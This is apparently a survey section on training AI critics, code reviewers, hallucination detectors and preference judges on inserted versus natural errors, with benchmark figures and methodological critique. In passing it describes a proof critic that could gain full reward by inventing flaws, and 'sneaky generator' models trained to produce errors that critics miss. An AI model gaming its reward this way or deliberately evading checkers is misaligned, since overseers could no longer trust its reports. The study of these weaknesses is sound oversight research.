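McAleese and colleagues tested critics on inserted bugs held out of training and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a rater had already found. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than the natural ones, but their mix differed considerably from that of ChatGPT's own errors.

The natural set has a selection bias because it contains only bugs that a person noticed. Suppose half of a model's bugs are obvious and half are subtle, and raters find 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Obvious bugs then make up 80% of the natural set. A critic that catches 90% of obvious bugs and 40% of subtle ones would score 80% on this set but catch only 65% of all bugs and 50% of those the raters missed.

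A more recent benchmark, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), shows a gap of this kind. It tests code review agents on bugs that people found and fixed in real software projects. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs found before the code became part of the project, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Even the later group leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

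### Results on inserted and natural bugs

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the first |
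|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The first figure's published margin of error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. But a preferred critique doesn't necessarily catch more bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems. CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs before OpenAI added a search step that made its critiques longer.

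But ChatGPT had received more training, so McAleese and colleagues also trained a version of it for about as long as CriticGPT. CriticGPT found more of the problems in code with natural bugs than this version did, and made fewer false claims. This is the clearest evidence that training mostly on inserted bugs helped with natural ones.

The team also trained critics only on rankings for unedited code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, which the researchers attribute to those rankings being less consistent. But GPT-4 did the grading, with no human evaluation, and the paper gives no scores. The comparison also doesn't test the most obvious alternative, training on natural bugs that come with descriptions.

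Another experiment partly avoided the selection bias by looking for errors that raters had missed. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was therefore useful outside its training domain, although most of its objections didn't substantially change the rating.

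CriticGPT's approach was less successful on hard programming problems. Contractors saw two model-written solutions, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The team had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions.

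### What the critic left out and what it invented

CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. The rankings probably encouraged this, because they gave critiques the most credit for mentioning the inserted bug.

CriticGPT also still invented problems, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques but more than critiques written by people alone. Both main test sets contain only code with known bugs, so they can't show how often CriticGPT objects to correct code.

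OpenAI could control how many problems the critic reported. Its search step makes the critic start new comments, keeps the most promising versions and generates 28 candidate critiques. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Raising λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would most improve the training of ChatGPT, because comparing the options would have meant repeating the whole process for each one.

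### Could a model recognise the edited code?

A person's edits to model-written code might leave construction artefacts, such as a change in style. To check for obvious ones, the team trained classifiers to predict whether someone had edited a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

Because the small models failed, the edited answers probably had no crude giveaway, such as a consistent difference in length or formatting. The larger models may have picked up subtler traces of the editing, or they may have been better at finding bugs. The test can't distinguish these explanations because every edited answer also had a bug. Having contractors make some harmless edits would have helped to distinguish them, since a classifier that flagged those too would be responding to the editing. Some of the unedited code probably contained natural bugs, which would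 make the task harder for a classifier that looked for bugs. The test also doesn't show that the inserted bugs were realistic.

Artefacts are also less of a problem for a critic than for a classifier, because a critic has to identify the bug to get credit for it. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

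### Models trained to insert errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping these would be closer to a model's usual mistakes. Later researchers have tried this mainly in mathematics, with critics that judge each step of a solution.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps into wrong ones and a critic to detect them. Both models were first trained on real errors that people had labelled in model-written solutions. To confirm that an altered step was wrong, the team had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The generator then received a reward for each valid error that the critic missed.

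On ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions with human labels, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round of this game and to 77.7% after two. The second round helped only when the generator and critic were well matched. The updated generator won 13.2% of the time against the updated critic, and training on those examples lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. The updated generator won 32.5% of the time against the original critic, and training on those examples raised the critic's accuracy to 77.7%.

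Accuracy sometimes rose while the catch rate fell. On DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions from reasoning models, average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, entirely because of fewer false alarms. The share of correct steps accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, while the share of wrong steps caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used a similar game to train a model that scores steps, then used its scores to guide other models as they solved problems. The average gain over the strongest earlier trained scorer was about 2.3 percentage points when calculated from the individual benchmark results, although the team reports 3.4. Their scorer still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. The researchers suspect that the generator struggled to produce such errors, which would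 be the same weakness CriticGPT had with rare bug types.

In software, recent work has mostly used inserted bugs to train models that fix code. *BugPilot* did this with bugs that a coding agent introduced either deliberately or by accident. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 49.9% of test problems after its initial training. Further training on solutions to the deliberate bugs left this score unchanged, while training on solutions to the accidental ones raised it to 51.9%. The deliberate bugs fell mostly into a few types, perhaps because the agent's instructions suggested those types. The advantage of accidental bugs is uncertain, though, because the same kind of training lowered a smaller model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

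*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) combines deliberately inserted bugs with mistakes made while trying to fix them. One agent earns rewards for inserting bugs that are neither too easy nor too hard to fix, and failed attempts to fix them become new training bugs.

Training on inserted errors may not teach a model to catch its own, even when the two closely match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to notice and correct errors in their working on multiplication and Sudoku problems. The team designed the multiplication errors after studying real ones, and their error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the models' own mistakes exactly. Yet one model noticed 83% of inserted multiplication errors but only 20% of those made by a version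 of itself trained without inserted errors. The researchers attribute the gap to the inserted errors appearing at random steps, whereas a model's own errors depend on what it has written so far. These models were checking work like their own, so a separate critic might do better.

### Critics trained on natural errors

Natural errors can also train a good critic if there is a way to check its criticism without inserted bugs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a critic to predict the scores. If the critique followed the required format, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was the predicted score and s was the expert score. A critic could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while describing a flaw that wasn't there.

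To prevent this, experts also judged whether the critiques described real problems, and the team trained a second model to do the same. Adding this model's score to the critic's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the proof scores. The improvement may be overstated, because the second model was also used to measure it. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced human labelling entirely, and the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgements.

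For code, test results can serve the same purpose. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to train a critic on model-written solutions to competition problems. A model solved 8.4% of the problems when it revised its solutions using its own critiques, 11.8% when it used the trained critic's, and 15.2% after three rounds of critique and revision with the trained critic.

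OpenAI has since built a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They let the new reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. One of their tests still uses only problems that people had already confirmed, so the reviewer gets no credit for finding new ones. They also track whether programmers change their code after a comment. Programmers did so for 46% of comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% of comments on human-written code.

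## Hallucination detectors trained on errors written by language models

Language models usually write the errors used to train hallucination detectors, whereas people inserted most of the bugs that CriticGPT learned from. A hallucination detector compares a model's answer with evidence, such as a retrieved web page, and flags claims that the evidence does not support. Some detectors judge whole sentences, while others mark the exact words that are unsupported.

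In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) used the same human-labelled answers to test detectors trained on errors written on request, errors provoked by withholding evidence, and errors people found in ordinary answers.

New work still relies heavily on errors that language models write on request. These errors are cheap to produce and already labelled. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) mentions that developers can also insert new errors for each test, which helps if models have already seen the old ones in training.

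### Errors written on request

In *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT writes wrong answers to a question, and a filter then picks the most convincing one. In the question-answering part, most of the wrong answers can be identified by their length, as the opening section described, although the paper calls its generated answers "highly similar" to the correct ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the wrong answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14.

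Later methods start from good text and change only part of it. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduces FAVA, a detector that also corrects the errors it finds. According to Huang and Lane, a language model created FAVA's training data by inserting errors into accurate passages based on Wikipedia and marking each one. FAVA learned to copy a passage with markers around the unsupported words. The good and bad text are therefore similar in length and style, although the inserted words may still stand out.

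A model does not always write the error it was asked for. *HAD* (2025) used GPT-4o to introduce specified types of error into correct outputs, then prompted it again to check the results. The check rejected 17.7% of them and left about 90,000 examples. Because the same model did both jobs, the check probably missed some of its misunderstandings.

The training data for MiniCheck, a fact-checker for single claims, also includes bad examples made by changing the evidence. GPT-4 helped to build the data in two ways. The first method splits a claim into separate facts and builds a document in which several sentences together support them. The second summarises a real document, uses the summary as the claim, and removes sentences from the document to leave the claim unsupported. The same claim can therefore be a good example when paired with the full document and a bad one when paired with the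 shortened version, so the fact-checker has to compare the claim with the document instead of relying on its wording. The label is wrong if the remaining sentences still support the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that a model with 770 million parameters, trained on such data, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

### Errors provoked by withholding the evidence

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, wanted real model errors without the cost of finding them in ordinary use. They built PsiloQA in four steps:

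1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of varying difficulty, with answers.
2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without seeing the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the expected answer, and marks the words that conflict with them.
4. Filters remove refusals, questions of opinion, and questions that make no sense without the passage.

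This produced 63,792 training examples in 14 languages. The labelling cost about $535, or less than a cent per answer. The team roughly estimates that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000, or 50 cents per answer.

GPT-4o's labels were fairly good. On 100 English answers, the overlap was 71.0% between GPT-4o's markings and the combined markings of three people, and 76.8% between pairs of people. The team measured overlap as the number of characters that both sides marked, divided by the number that at least one side marked.

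PsiloQA's errors are semi-natural, in Belikova and Rykov's terms, and withholding the passage probably affects which errors occur. A model without the passage tends to misremember facts, while a model given the passage can misread it or add to it. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that some types of error may be scarce in their data.

### Labelled ordinary answers

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six language models 2,965 ordinary tasks with the evidence included. The models answered questions from web passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and nightlife venues from structured records and customer reviews. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each of the 17,790 answers, and a third reviewed the answers on which they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error and 78.8%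 of the time on where it was.

Annotators found errors in 43.1% of the answers, ranging from 29.1% for questions to 68.6% for business descriptions. The annotation rules account for some of these errors. Annotators marked statements that the evidence did not mention, even ones that might well be true. They also marked descriptions that treated a blank field in the record as a "no". A detector trained on these labels learns these rules along with more general signs of error.

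In 2024, a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth reached an F1 of 78.7% at identifying answers with errors, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo working from a prompt. GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the bad answers but flagged about 2.1 answers for every bad one in the test. Using the trained detector to choose between two models' answers, by taking the one with fewer flagged passages, also reduced errors. The share of answers with errors fell from 52.4% to 41.1% with two weak models and from 9.8% to 5.6% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

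### Testing on other people's data

Rykov and colleagues compared provoked and ordinary errors directly. They trained the same small model on PsiloQA's English part, on RAGTruth's question-answering part, or on both, and tested it on three other collections. The table shows the overlap between the characters the model marked as errors and the labelled errors.

| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
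|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA's benchmark | 14.5% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| HalluEntity (biographies) | 28.1% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Mu-SHROOM (general questions, English) | 40.3% | 58.5% | 55.9% |

Training on PsiloQA gave much better results on Mu-SHROOM than training on RAGTruth, but PsiloQA had several advantages. Its English part has nearly 23,000 examples, against about 5,000 in RAGTruth's question-answering part. Its answers also came from the same language models that produced Mu-SHROOM's. And in all three test sets, models answered from memory, as they did in PsiloQA. The result therefore shows that cheap, provoked errors can be better training data than carefully labelled natural ones when they match the test conditions, but not that they are better in general.

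Huang and Lane tested on a wider range of text with SHAM-Bench, which combines 6,461 answers, summaries and translations from six human-labelled datasets. About 41% of them come from RAGTruth, which favours detectors trained on that dataset, so the table below separates RAGTruth's three test sets from the other six. The table shows F1 for identifying sentences that contain errors, averaged from the published scores for each test set. LettuceDetect is a small model trained on RAGTruth's labels, and GPT-5-mini was prompted to do the task.

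| Detector | Source of the training errors | RAGTruth's test sets | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | Ordinary answers (RAGTruth) | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| LettuceDetect | Ordinary answers (RAGTruth) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| PsiloQA detector | Answers without evidence | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| FAVA | Inserted errors | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| MiniCheck (7B version) | Constructed documents and claims | 0.56 | 0.68 |
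| GPT-5-mini | No detector training | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Outside RAGTruth, the detectors trained on natural errors had no advantage. MiniCheck, whose training errors were the most artificial, did slightly better than any other trained detector. The detectors also differ in size and design, so the table cannot isolate the effect of training data. The ranking also depends on the task. MiniCheck cannot mark exact words. On that task, the four other trained detectors averaged between 0.32 and 0.37 outside RAGTruth, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.46.

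FAVA did poorly even on its own benchmark of real model answers with human labels. Its F1 for marking exact words was 0.235, compared with 0.327 for the Llama detector trained on RAGTruth. This is the closest comparison in SHAM-Bench between training on inserted errors and training on natural ones. It favours natural errors, although FAVA uses a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and the other detector uses one with 13 billion.

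The scoring method accounts for some of the larger differences. Huang and Lane average the scores of individual answers, and an answer with no labelled error apparently scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. Across all of RAGTruth, 71% of answers to questions, 70% of summaries and 31% of business descriptions have no labelled error. If the test sets are similar, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.71, 0.70 and 0.31. FAVA scored 0.70, 0.77 and 0.27, so its respectable average on RAGTruth may be due in large part to how often it flags nothing. The same rule greatly lowers the PsiloQA detector's score, because that detector often flags something in answers with no labelled error.

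### Error rates carried over from training

Huang and Lane trace that tendency to the training data. In the English data used to train the PsiloQA detector, 96% of the answers contain errors (the share across all 14 languages is about 78%), and the detector marked too much text as wrong in collections where errors were less common. The Llama detector was trained on RAGTruth's summaries, most of which contain few or no errors, and it marked too little in summaries from other collections.

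Bayes' rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that good and bad answers look the same in training and in use, and only the share of bad ones changes. The odds that an answer is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good. A detector trained at one error rate and used at another gets these odds wrong by the factor

(training share bad / training share good) / (actual share bad / actual share good)

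With 96% bad answers in training and 29% in use, the factor is (0.96/0.04) / (0.29/0.71), or about 59. An answer with a 10% chance of containing an error has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 59 gives odds of about 6.5 to 1, so the detector would report an 87% chance. As with the bug detectors, a stricter cut-off can correct this, but it would not help the detector recognise kinds of error it never learned.

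The training error rate cannot be the whole explanation, because LettuceDetect was trained on the same labels as the Llama detector and behaved differently. On a set of older summaries, 91% of which contain errors, LettuceDetect caught an average of 75% of the labelled words, while the Llama detector caught an average of 42%. LettuceDetect classifies each word separately, whereas the Llama detector writes out the passages it identifies as unsupported. This difference may affect how readily each one flags text.

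Huang and Lane conclude that balancing good and bad examples is not enough. They recommend including plenty of rare error types while either keeping the error rate expected in use or accounting for it explicitly.

### Injected errors in peer reviews

HalluPeer tests injected errors at a realistic base rate. Lin and colleagues started with nine broad types of error, such as wrong numbers, exaggeration and faulty reasoning. Three language models divided these into more specific types, and people removed overlaps, leaving 205. A model then matched error types to suitable sentences in real reviews, so that a wrong number would go into a discussion of results rather than a comment on the writing. Qwen3-32B rewrote the chosen sentences to include these errors. To reduce the risk of hidden errors in the good examples, the team used only reviews that agreed with the summary of all the reviews of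 the same paper.

The best detector trained on these injected errors, a version of Qwen3-32B, caught all 20 real errors in 1,161 reviews, but only about 7% of its flags were right. In a separate check, the team inspected 200 items that the detector had flagged in a larger set of real reviews and confirmed 11 errors, a precision of 5.5%. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting a paper's own exaggerated claims, which were unsupported but not invented by the reviewers.

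Training on the injected errors also helped a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its false alarm rate fell from 34.0% to 23.1%, and the number of real errors it caught rose from 14 to 16.

The injected errors do not seem to have been too easy to detect. Before training, Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the reviews with injected errors, compared with 19 of the 20 with real ones. But two experts identified the real errors, and they may have missed subtler ones.

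The detector's scores barely changed when Lin and colleagues tested it on errors from two other language models, so it had learned little specific to Qwen's writing. It could still have used signs of rewriting as a clue, because only the bad reviews contained rewritten sentences. It cannot have relied on that alone, since it also caught errors that reviewers had made themselves. As with CriticGPT's training data, harmless edits to some of the good examples would show whether signs of rewriting contributed to its scores.

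### Shortcuts in natural data

RAGTruth's error rate varies between tasks, so a detector can score well by recognising the task instead of the errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* examines detectors that use a language model's internal activity. On RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, four published detectors of this kind had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.75.

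The researchers compared the detectors with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The published percentages imply that 226 of the 450 test answers contained errors. The rule catches 123 of these (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 answers without errors (12%). Its AUC is 0.71, about the same as the detectors'.

Evaluating each task separately removes this shortcut. One detector, ReDeEP, had an AUC of 0.73 on the tasks combined, but 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Business descriptions are easy to recognise from the structured records in the prompt, and a simple classifier identified them perfectly from the model's internal activity.

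The detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth also failed to transfer to SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, where their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers recommend comparing any detector with simple rules of this kind and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used to train or tune it.

Detectors trained on RAGTruth learn more than the shortcut. The Llama detector that Niu and colleagues trained, which uses text instead of internal activity as input, also did well within single tasks. On summaries alone, its F1 was 59.1%, compared with 47.6% for prompted GPT-4-turbo.

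### Trained detectors and prompted models

Tests on synthetic errors tend to favour trained detectors. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024), trained detectors averaged an F1 of about 0.94 and prompted models averaged 0.61, but the same language model wrote both the training and test errors. In *FRED* (2025), a fine-tuned Phi-4, a fairly small model, beat OpenAI's prompted o3 on FAVA's data. On HalluPeer's synthetic reviews, trained detectors were 84% to 90% accurate, while prompted GPT-5.2 was 58% accurate.

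Results on natural errors are less favourable to training. Across SHAM-Bench's six tasks, prompted GPT-5-mini averaged an F1 of 0.691 for finding sentences with errors, compared with 0.638 for the best trained detectors. The trained Llama detector was better at marking the exact words, scoring 0.518 to GPT-5-mini's 0.498, but only because of its results on RAGTruth. GPT-5-mini is a small model by current standards, so a stronger prompted model may well have beaten the trained detectors by more at finding sentences with errors.

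Letting the prompted model reason before answering raised GPT-5-mini's F1 for exact words from 0.425 to 0.498, and that of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, from 0.298 to 0.442. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked errors in answers that had none. Automatically optimising the prompt on five examples per dataset helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

Faulty labels may make the prompted models look less capable than they are. GPT-5-mini's markings overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 labelled errors. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the other 2,524, and it attributed 64% of these misses to questionable labels. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, and GPT-5.4 may tend to agree with GPT-5-mini because both come from the same developer. Most of the remaining misses were subtle errors, such as a claim slightly broader than the evidence allowed.

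In the test on real peer reviews, prompting worked well with Claude Opus 4.7 (see the opening section) but not with weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, caught all 20 errors but wrongly flagged 33.0% of the sound reviews, compared with 22.1% for the trained Qwen3-32B. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector as a first screen, so that a person or a stronger model would check 272 reviews instead of all 1,161.

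## Language model judges trained on constructed pairs of answers

A hallucination detector can check an answer against evidence, but many requests, such as drafting a letter, have nothing to check against. For these, it is easier to say which of two answers is better than whether either is good. Many judges therefore learn from preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same instruction. Human preferences are expensive to collect and go out of date as models improve, so some developers construct pairs in which they know in advance which answer is worse.

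### How a judge learns from pairs

A reward model gives each answer a score, s. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that answer a is better than answer b:

P(a is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

The loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. A model that cannot tell the two answers apart gives each a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.693.

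Suppose that the better answers to an instruction come from a distribution p and the worse ones from q, and that the judge sees each pair in random order. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a is the better answer is

p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + q(a)p(b))

Dividing the top and bottom by p(a)q(b) gives the Bradley–Terry formula with s = log(p/q). The ideal score therefore depends on the same ratio as the score from a classifier that rates one output at a time. If a fault is equally common among the better and the worse answers, training does not push the judge to penalise it, however serious it is.

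A language model judge usually writes out its reasoning before naming a winner. Such judges often favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Stricter tests therefore present each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge is right both times. This measure is called position-consistent accuracy, and random guessing scores 25% on it.

### The Self-Taught Evaluator

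Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge at Meta without any human preference labels. They started from Llama-3-70B, an open language model, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take real instructions from chatbot users and keep the 20,582 that a model classifies as reasoning tasks.
2. Have a model, Mixtral, answer each instruction normally. This is the better answer.
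3. Have Mixtral write a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and answer that one well. This is the worse answer to the original instruction.
4. Have the current judge compare the two answers 15 times, with reasoning. Keep one judgment that picks the intended winner, or drop the pair if there is none. (Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round.)
5. Train a fresh copy of Llama-3-70B on the judgments, then return to step 4 with the new judge.

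For example, a request to reverse a list without changing the original might become a request to reverse it in place, so a correct answer to the new request would be a bad answer to the first.

The way each pair is constructed determines which answer should lose, as with CriticGPT's inserted bugs. The fourth step adds reasoning for the judge to imitate and removes some mislabelled pairs, but it is a lenient filter. A judge that picks the intended winner only 10% of the time still has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of picking it at least once in 15 attempts. Training on a mislabelled pair that passes the filter teaches the judge to argue for the wrong verdict.

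The team tested the judge on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs in four categories. For comparison, they trained Llama-3-70B in the same way on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled examples.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
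| Self-Taught Evaluator, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Trained on human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

The constructed pairs produced a slightly better overall score than the human labels. But they improved reasoning only a little, even though every training instruction was a reasoning task. The human labels produced a much better reasoning score.

The largest gain was in Chat Hard. Many of its pairs come from LLMBar, an older test set in which the worse answer also responds to a related but different instruction. The Self-Taught Evaluator's training data therefore contained much the same kind of error.

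Gains were smaller on ordinary answers that people had compared or rated. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 examples rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### Good answers to another question

A good answer to another question is fluent, well organised and probably about as accurate as the better answer, so the judge has to check whether each answer does what the user asked. This skill is useful and harder to learn than recognising the random replies that dialogue scorers were trained on. But if calculation errors are about as common in the worse answers as in the better ones, the pairs provide little training in finding them.

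Asking the model directly for bad answers produced a weaker judge, which scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained using altered instructions. Answers requested this way may show more obvious signs of being deliberately bad.

Wang and colleagues also built pairs from real errors. They sampled solutions to school mathematics problems and used those with the wrong final answer as the worse answers. The resulting judge scored higher on reasoning than the judge trained with altered instructions (83.0 against 81.6) but lower on Chat Hard (58.8 against 70.6), so each kind of worse answer helped most with the errors it resembled.

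*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator on harder benchmarks. The paper also introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that writes an evaluation plan before comparing the answers. EvalPlanner's training data combined 17,588 of the Self-Taught Evaluator's pairs with 4,141 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

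| Benchmark | What the judge must notice | Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner (from Llama-3.1-70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A mixture of faults | 84.0 | 90.0 | 93.9 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle changes in content, despite differences in style | 64.9 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | A broken constraint, such as a word limit | 44.4 | 46.8 | 56.6 |
| JudgeBench | Errors in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

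GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers, so their errors are real mistakes by a strong model of the time. Neither trained judge was clearly better at finding them than the prompted model. The Self-Taught Evaluator's two-point drop is only seven of the 350 pairs and could easily be chance, but its six-point advantage on RewardBench did not appear on JudgeBench.

The training method also matters. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of mixture as EvalPlanner but trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct verdict. This raised the position-consistent accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%. EvalPlanner reached 56.6% from the same starting model, so its training method had evidently not made full use of the pairs.

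Some of the improvement came from greater consistency rather than better detection of errors. Training raised the position-consistent accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of J1 from 32.3% to 42.0%. Its average accuracy across the two answer orders, calculated from the published figures, rose only from about 55% to 57%. The untrained model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other, and training reduced this imbalance. Constructed pairs are well suited to reducing it because a developer can swap the two answers without needing a new label.

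### FARE's checked answers and injected errors

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, objected to two features of the Self-Taught Evaluator's data. All the answers came from one fixed model, so the judge saw little variety, and the method produces only pairs, which can't teach a judge to find the wrong step in a solution. They trained their own judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples. About 1.4 million came from existing collections labelled by people or strong models, and the team made the rest in two ways.

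For questions with a known answer, they sampled up to 20 responses per question from 12 models and compared each response with the known answer. The wrong responses are errors the models made when asked to answer the question. Using 12 models reduces the risk that a judge learns one model's habits.

For tool calls, in which a model sends a command to another program, the team started with correct calls and injected errors, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type. These labels are reliable because the rules for a valid call are strict, so a syntax error is definitely a fault, whereas a changed word in an essay may do no harm.

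The next table compares FARE's larger version with gpt-oss-20B, the open model it started from, and with GPT-5. PPE Correctness uses pairs of real answers to questions with known solutions, and When2Call tests judgments about tool use.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B, prompted | FARE-20B | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
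| When2Call | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

The largest gain was in tool use, the area where the team had injected errors. The original model may have had the most room to improve there, and the scores don't separate the effects of the different data sources. Still, synthetic errors that were easy to produce accompanied a large improvement, probably because real mistakes in tool calls often break the same formal rules. On the other three benchmarks, training produced smaller gains, and FARE still scored lower than a stronger model that had no special training as a judge.

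A judge's usefulness can depend on its size as well as its accuracy. FARE is small enough to check large numbers of answers while another model trains. When Xu and colleagues used it to reward correct answers, the models they trained performed up to 14.1% better than those trained with a checker that only compared text.

### Real answers labelled by a model

A program with rigid rules often fails to compare an answer correctly with a known solution. It may mark "2.00" wrong when the solution reads "2", or fail to find the final answer in a long response. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to make this comparison without constructing any wrong answers. They collected the responses of 36 models to 15 sets of questions. A larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, then labelled each response correct or incorrect, given the question and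 reference answer. The classifier has 210 million parameters and learned from about a million of these labels.

This is TrueTeacher's approach with an easier labelling task. Eleven people checked a sample of Nemotron's labels and agreed with them in 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. That is higher agreement than in the small check of TrueTeacher's labels, probably because the labeller has a reference answer and only has to decide whether another answer matches it.

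| Type of question | Fixed text-matching rules | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

These figures measure agreement with Nemotron's labels, so repeating Nemotron's mistakes raises the classifier's score. The human check suggests that such mistakes are rare overall. The base rate also inflates some individual scores. The classifier was 92.5% accurate on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. But BLEURT, an older text-comparison model, scored about 85% there and only 15% on an easy science test, which suggests that it marked almost every answer as wrong.

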